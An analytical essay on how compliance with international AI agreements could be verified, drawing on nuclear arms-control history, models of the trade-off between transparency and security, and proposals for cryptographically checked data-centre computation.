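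States may accept a treaty without verification if they see little military value in cheating. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Some governments considered chemical weapons more useful in war, and states did not agree to a treaty on them until they had solved verification, which took decades.

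Timeliness is easier to work out. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 150 days. Monitors notice it after 40 days, investigators need another 30 to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments need 45 more to agree on a response, which then comes on day 115. If the monitors get a report only every 90 days, the response could come as late as day 165, after the developer has copied the model. If a software setting can make a drone autonomous instantly, no inspection schedule would be fast enough, and inspectors would have to look for the capability in advance.

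Nitze also required the response to remove the benefit of the violation, which a protest may not do. The kind of response affects how much evidence verifiers need. An unexplained power reading is enough to justify a question, because a compliant state can answer it. Cutting off a country's chip supply because of the same reading would be reckless, given how many alarms are false. A treaty could therefore set a low standard of evidence for asking questions, a higher one for a special inspection and the highest for sanctions.

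### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials and their critics have described verification that is good enough as "adequate" or "effective". The Heritage Foundation called for "adequate verification procedures" in its 1978 paper on SALT, the US-Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms. Ten years later, Secretary of State George Shultz testified, in a passage that Harack and colleagues quote, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He then said that the INF Treaty contained what was needed for "effective verification".

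"Effective" sounds stricter than "adequate," but neither word specifies how likely detection must be or how soon it must come. Nitze's standard would be a reasonable reading of either. The underlying dispute was over how much harm undetected cheating could do. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written late in the Cold War, rejected the assumption that secret violations brought only insignificant advantages. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 intercontinental missile as an example. It also argued that being able to observe an activity was quite different from being able to detect cheating. Two people could agree on everything a satellite can see but disagree about whether verification was adequate because one feared small violations more.

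Officials within a single government also argue at length about how much verification is enough and what scale of evasion would matter, according to a preface published by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The best-known example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites, where they might also spy. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

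Suppose that the instruments recorded 20 doubtful events a year, that 4 of them were secret tests, and that an inspection always revealed a test. Inspecting three of these events at random would catch at least one test about 51 per cent of the time, and inspecting seven would do so about 85 per cent of the time. If only one event was a secret test, the figures would be 15 and 35 per cent. Scientists could estimate these chances, but they could not supply a reason to require 51, 85 or any other percentage.

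Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, concludes that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to tolerate. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which also covers a dispute about "decoupling", or muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity without leaving other traces. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

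An AI treaty would raise the same kinds of question. Negotiators could write down the smallest undeclared training run that verifiers must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. The choice would still be political, but writing it down would make it harder for either side to change the standard later without anyone noticing.

### Proving that there is no violation

Finding one forbidden missile proves a violation, but no single observation proves that a country has no such missiles. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks the capability takes a lot of evidence, and sceptics can always suspect a hidden laboratory.

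How reassuring a clean inspection is depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation and on what the government believed beforehand. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Inspectors would find a violation 68 per cent of the time and never accuse a compliant state. If they find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to

(0.1 × 0.32) / (0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9) ≈ 0.034,

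or about 3 per cent. A more suspicious government that started at 50 per cent would still put the chance at 24 per cent after reading the same report. Neither has made a mistake in its reasoning.

The United States was in the suspicious government's position over Iraq in 2002. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but US intelligence agencies concluded that it was still pursuing them. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes well in the past, so the agencies weren't surprised to find little evidence.

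Some scholars have argued that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that a large enough force of inspectors could have watched every possible site. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, established the absence of weapons at modest cost despite an insurgency. However, that group worked in an occupied country, so its success shows that proof was possible with full access but is little evidence of what a government in power would allow.

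Harack and colleagues explain that, besides checking declarations and looking for omissions, verifiers can use the fact that some necessary inputs are finite. For example, a chip doing confirmed permitted work can't do something else at the same time.

Suppose verifiers know of a million AI chips in a country and have accounted for 970,000. That leaves at most 30,000 known chips for undeclared training. If only runs on 100,000 chips or more would be militarily significant, the verifiers have met Nitze's standard, though smaller violations remain possible. This conclusion would be wrong if the country also made chips in secret, and better algorithms could eventually make 30,000 chips enough for a militarily significant run.

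### What inspections give away

A state could remove much of the doubt about its compliance by opening everything to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it usually refuses because the same access would help its rivals in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main reason arms control is so rare.

They set out the argument in a mathematical model in which one state might arm and the other watches it. Leaving out an adjustment for the passage of time, the state that might arm complies if

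[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The expression in square brackets is therefore the chance that the deal collapses if the state cheats. S is the most the state could lose in such a collapse, G is what the new weapons would be worth to it compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

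If λ is 0.2, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 1, the condition becomes 1 + 4τ ≥ 3, so τ must be at least 0.5. This minimum is the "transparency requirement", and it plays the same role as the threshold in the earlier deterrence condition. If the state could arm slightly faster, with λ at 0.25 and the other values unchanged, the minimum would rise to about 0.73.

Monitoring also has a maximum level, called the "security requirement". Above it, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. If the maximum τ is 0.7, a deal is possible in the first example, where any value from 0.5 to 0.7 would work, but not in the second, where monitoring good enough to prevent cheating would reveal too much to be safe. In a version of the model where inspections expose nothing useful, the two states can always find a level of monitoring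 that works.

Iraq illustrates the conflict. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. US officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a state refusing inspectors has something to hide. Iraq is a reason for caution about this presumption, because although such a state may well be hiding something, it is not necessarily a violation.

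Even from a distance, a satellite can gather both evidence about treaty compliance and unrelated military intelligence on a single pass. SIPRI notes that states reserve the right to block the gathering of unrelated military intelligence, even where a treaty protects satellites from interference.

### Missile silos, biotechnology, data centres and drones

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain the difference with two variables, which Daley applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how closely the technology is tied to other military and civilian work, and it determines what else inspectors will see. Daley reports that Vaynman and Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology,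 and he places AI data centres between the two. The last row adds drones to the comparison.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What this means for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | High: large, fixed and visible from above | Low: the silos do little else | Satellites can do much of the work |
| Biotechnology | Low: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | High: the equipment sits in ordinary commercial plants | They need close access, which exposes trade secrets |
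| AI data centres | Mixed: the building is conspicuous, but the computation inside is invisible | High: the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military | They need to learn about the computation without seeing its contents |
| Armed drones with AI | Low for a rule on AI control: a software change can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one | High: drones share parts, software and radio links with other weapons | They need access to the most secret parts of a weapon |

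The rule matters as well as the technology. Under a ban on all armed drones, for example, distinguishability would be much higher.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar ranking using a different method. They rated how verifiable several kinds of agreement were in 2025 and how verifiable they might be after five years of serious effort. Rules on data-centre computation went from not verifiable to verifiable, while rules on AI-enabled weapons went only from "very limited" to "limited". They rated an agreement to pool resources for a shared international project as already verifiable, since the states involved would normally see how the project used those resources.

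The data-centre rating is more striking because it rests on pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might rapidly raise what a given amount of computation can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to regulate in detail. The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than tests, however, and the five years begin only when governments make the effort, so the date moves back for as long as they don't.

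### Daley's feedback loop

Daley is less optimistic. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. He thinks the problems of verifying it would feed on one another:

1. Monitoring that gives more assurance also gives away more secrets, and better analysis gets more of both out of the same data.
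2. The inspected state, fearing this, restricts what monitors may see.
3. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying.
4. Critics at home, whose consent the other government needs, use the doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

The loop then begins again, so a technically better monitor could make agreement harder. Daley assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's progress. If one of them expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance, it has no reason to give warning, and the design of the monitoring hardly matters.

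The claim that evidence providing assurance also reveals secrets is well supported, and Daley gives plausible examples for AI. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Harack and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between assurance and secrecy but stress that its severity varies. There would be none if a mechanism revealed only whether a state was complying, and a state loses nothing more when inspectors learn what foreign spies already know.

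Daley's loop also depends on the losses from better analysis outweighing the gains. Suppose verifiers need 20 visits a year and the inspected state would tolerate 30. Better analysis might let them manage with 10, but make each visit so revealing that the state would tolerate only 15. A deal would still be possible, and would fail only if the state would tolerate fewer than 10. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger for AI, and Daley claims only that a stronger monitor *can* narrow the room for agreement.

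States restrict access when they fear spying, as Iraq did. Britain opposed inspections between the wars partly to hide how small its military stocks were. But governments can change their minds about the danger. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Harack and colleagues suggest giving states fewer reasons to refuse, for example by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. Armies might put monitored chips in containers they could move to undisclosed places.

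Restrictions on what inspectors can see add doubt about compliance only if they hide facts that bear on the rule. Harack and colleagues' technical proposals are meant to hide only irrelevant facts, but some doubt would remain because finished chips are hard to check and a state may have hidden data centres.

Daley's argument is strongest on domestic critics. Harack and colleagues list the required level of certainty among the choices that states will have to make, and states will still face that choice even with better hardware. Gallagher's history shows how opponents can treat every conceivable evasion as proof that a treaty is unverifiable. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so troublesome only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. If the inspected state could safely accept monitoring that satisfied the other side's hawks, they would have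 less reason to object.

The INF Treaty supports them. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to US plants and could learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they worked on narrower inspections, although they knew these would let the Soviet Union hide some violations. Washington had lowered its demands, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Daley's loop. The 1963 talks ended differently again, with a treaty that did not cover the tests nobody could agree on how to inspect.

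The loop is therefore a danger for rules on data centres, but it isn't inevitable. It may describe rules on AI weapons better, although Daley didn't write about them. Verification zones would let an owner keep most of a drone's software closed, but critics abroad could then point to the closed parts. This is consistent with Harack and colleagues' low rating for weapons even after five years of work.

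### Revealing only whether a state complies

The most direct way to ease the trade-off is to give inspectors an answer without the information behind it. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a simple version for the INF Treaty, a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there.

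An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) made a similar proposal. The United States had accused Russia of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. The article suggested that Russia show one to American experts, who could look at features that determine range, such as the size of the fuel tanks, while Russia covered the rest. But Russia would choose which missile to show, so the experts would also need a way to confirm that the missiles in the field were the same.

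A third party could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides trusted the third party to be competent and discreet. A government might reasonably withhold that trust after the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq.

For AI, Harack and colleagues want to replace much of this trust with cryptography. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

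1. Hardware in the inspected state's data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data and software used in each computation. Like the hash of a drone's software, the code doesn't reveal what it was computed from.
2. The state later submits the data and software to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitment, so the state can't substitute something harmless.
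4. They run the other side's tests, which the inspected state can't see.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from security features in the AI chips or from new equipment that records all network traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips within months, though they say nobody yet knows how hard the network equipment would be to build and run at scale. New features inside the chips would take years to spread. In either case, both sides would have to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, because a hidden cable could bypass the system.

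The evidence so far comes from easier conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, explains in a summary that some recent Nvidia chips can already do this kind of confidential computing for low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. State secrets would need far better security, and a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that this doesn't show whether a whole treaty regime could withstand a hostile state.

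There may also be mathematical limits on checking AI computations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which covers civilian uses of AI rather than treaties, describes an ideal check as "succinct", meaning it takes much less work than repeating the computation, and "zero knowledge", meaning the checker learns only whether the claim is true. The paper cites an earlier proof that succinct checking has limits for certain computations that call on an outside component, even when nothing has to stay secret. Useful checks on a training run may still be possible, but designers can't assume that every AI computation will have one that is both succinct and zero knowledge.

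Even a perfect yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If inspectors could ask whether a training run was above any size they liked, ten well-chosen questions would cut the range of possible sizes by a factor of about a thousand. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Daley wants designers to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. He also wants the inspected state to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on.

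Daley proposes that the two sides test the tools together before their negotiating positions harden, and that they base any later demand for more access on tested evidence. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and trying out methods that were later used in the nuclear test ban's verification system. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.
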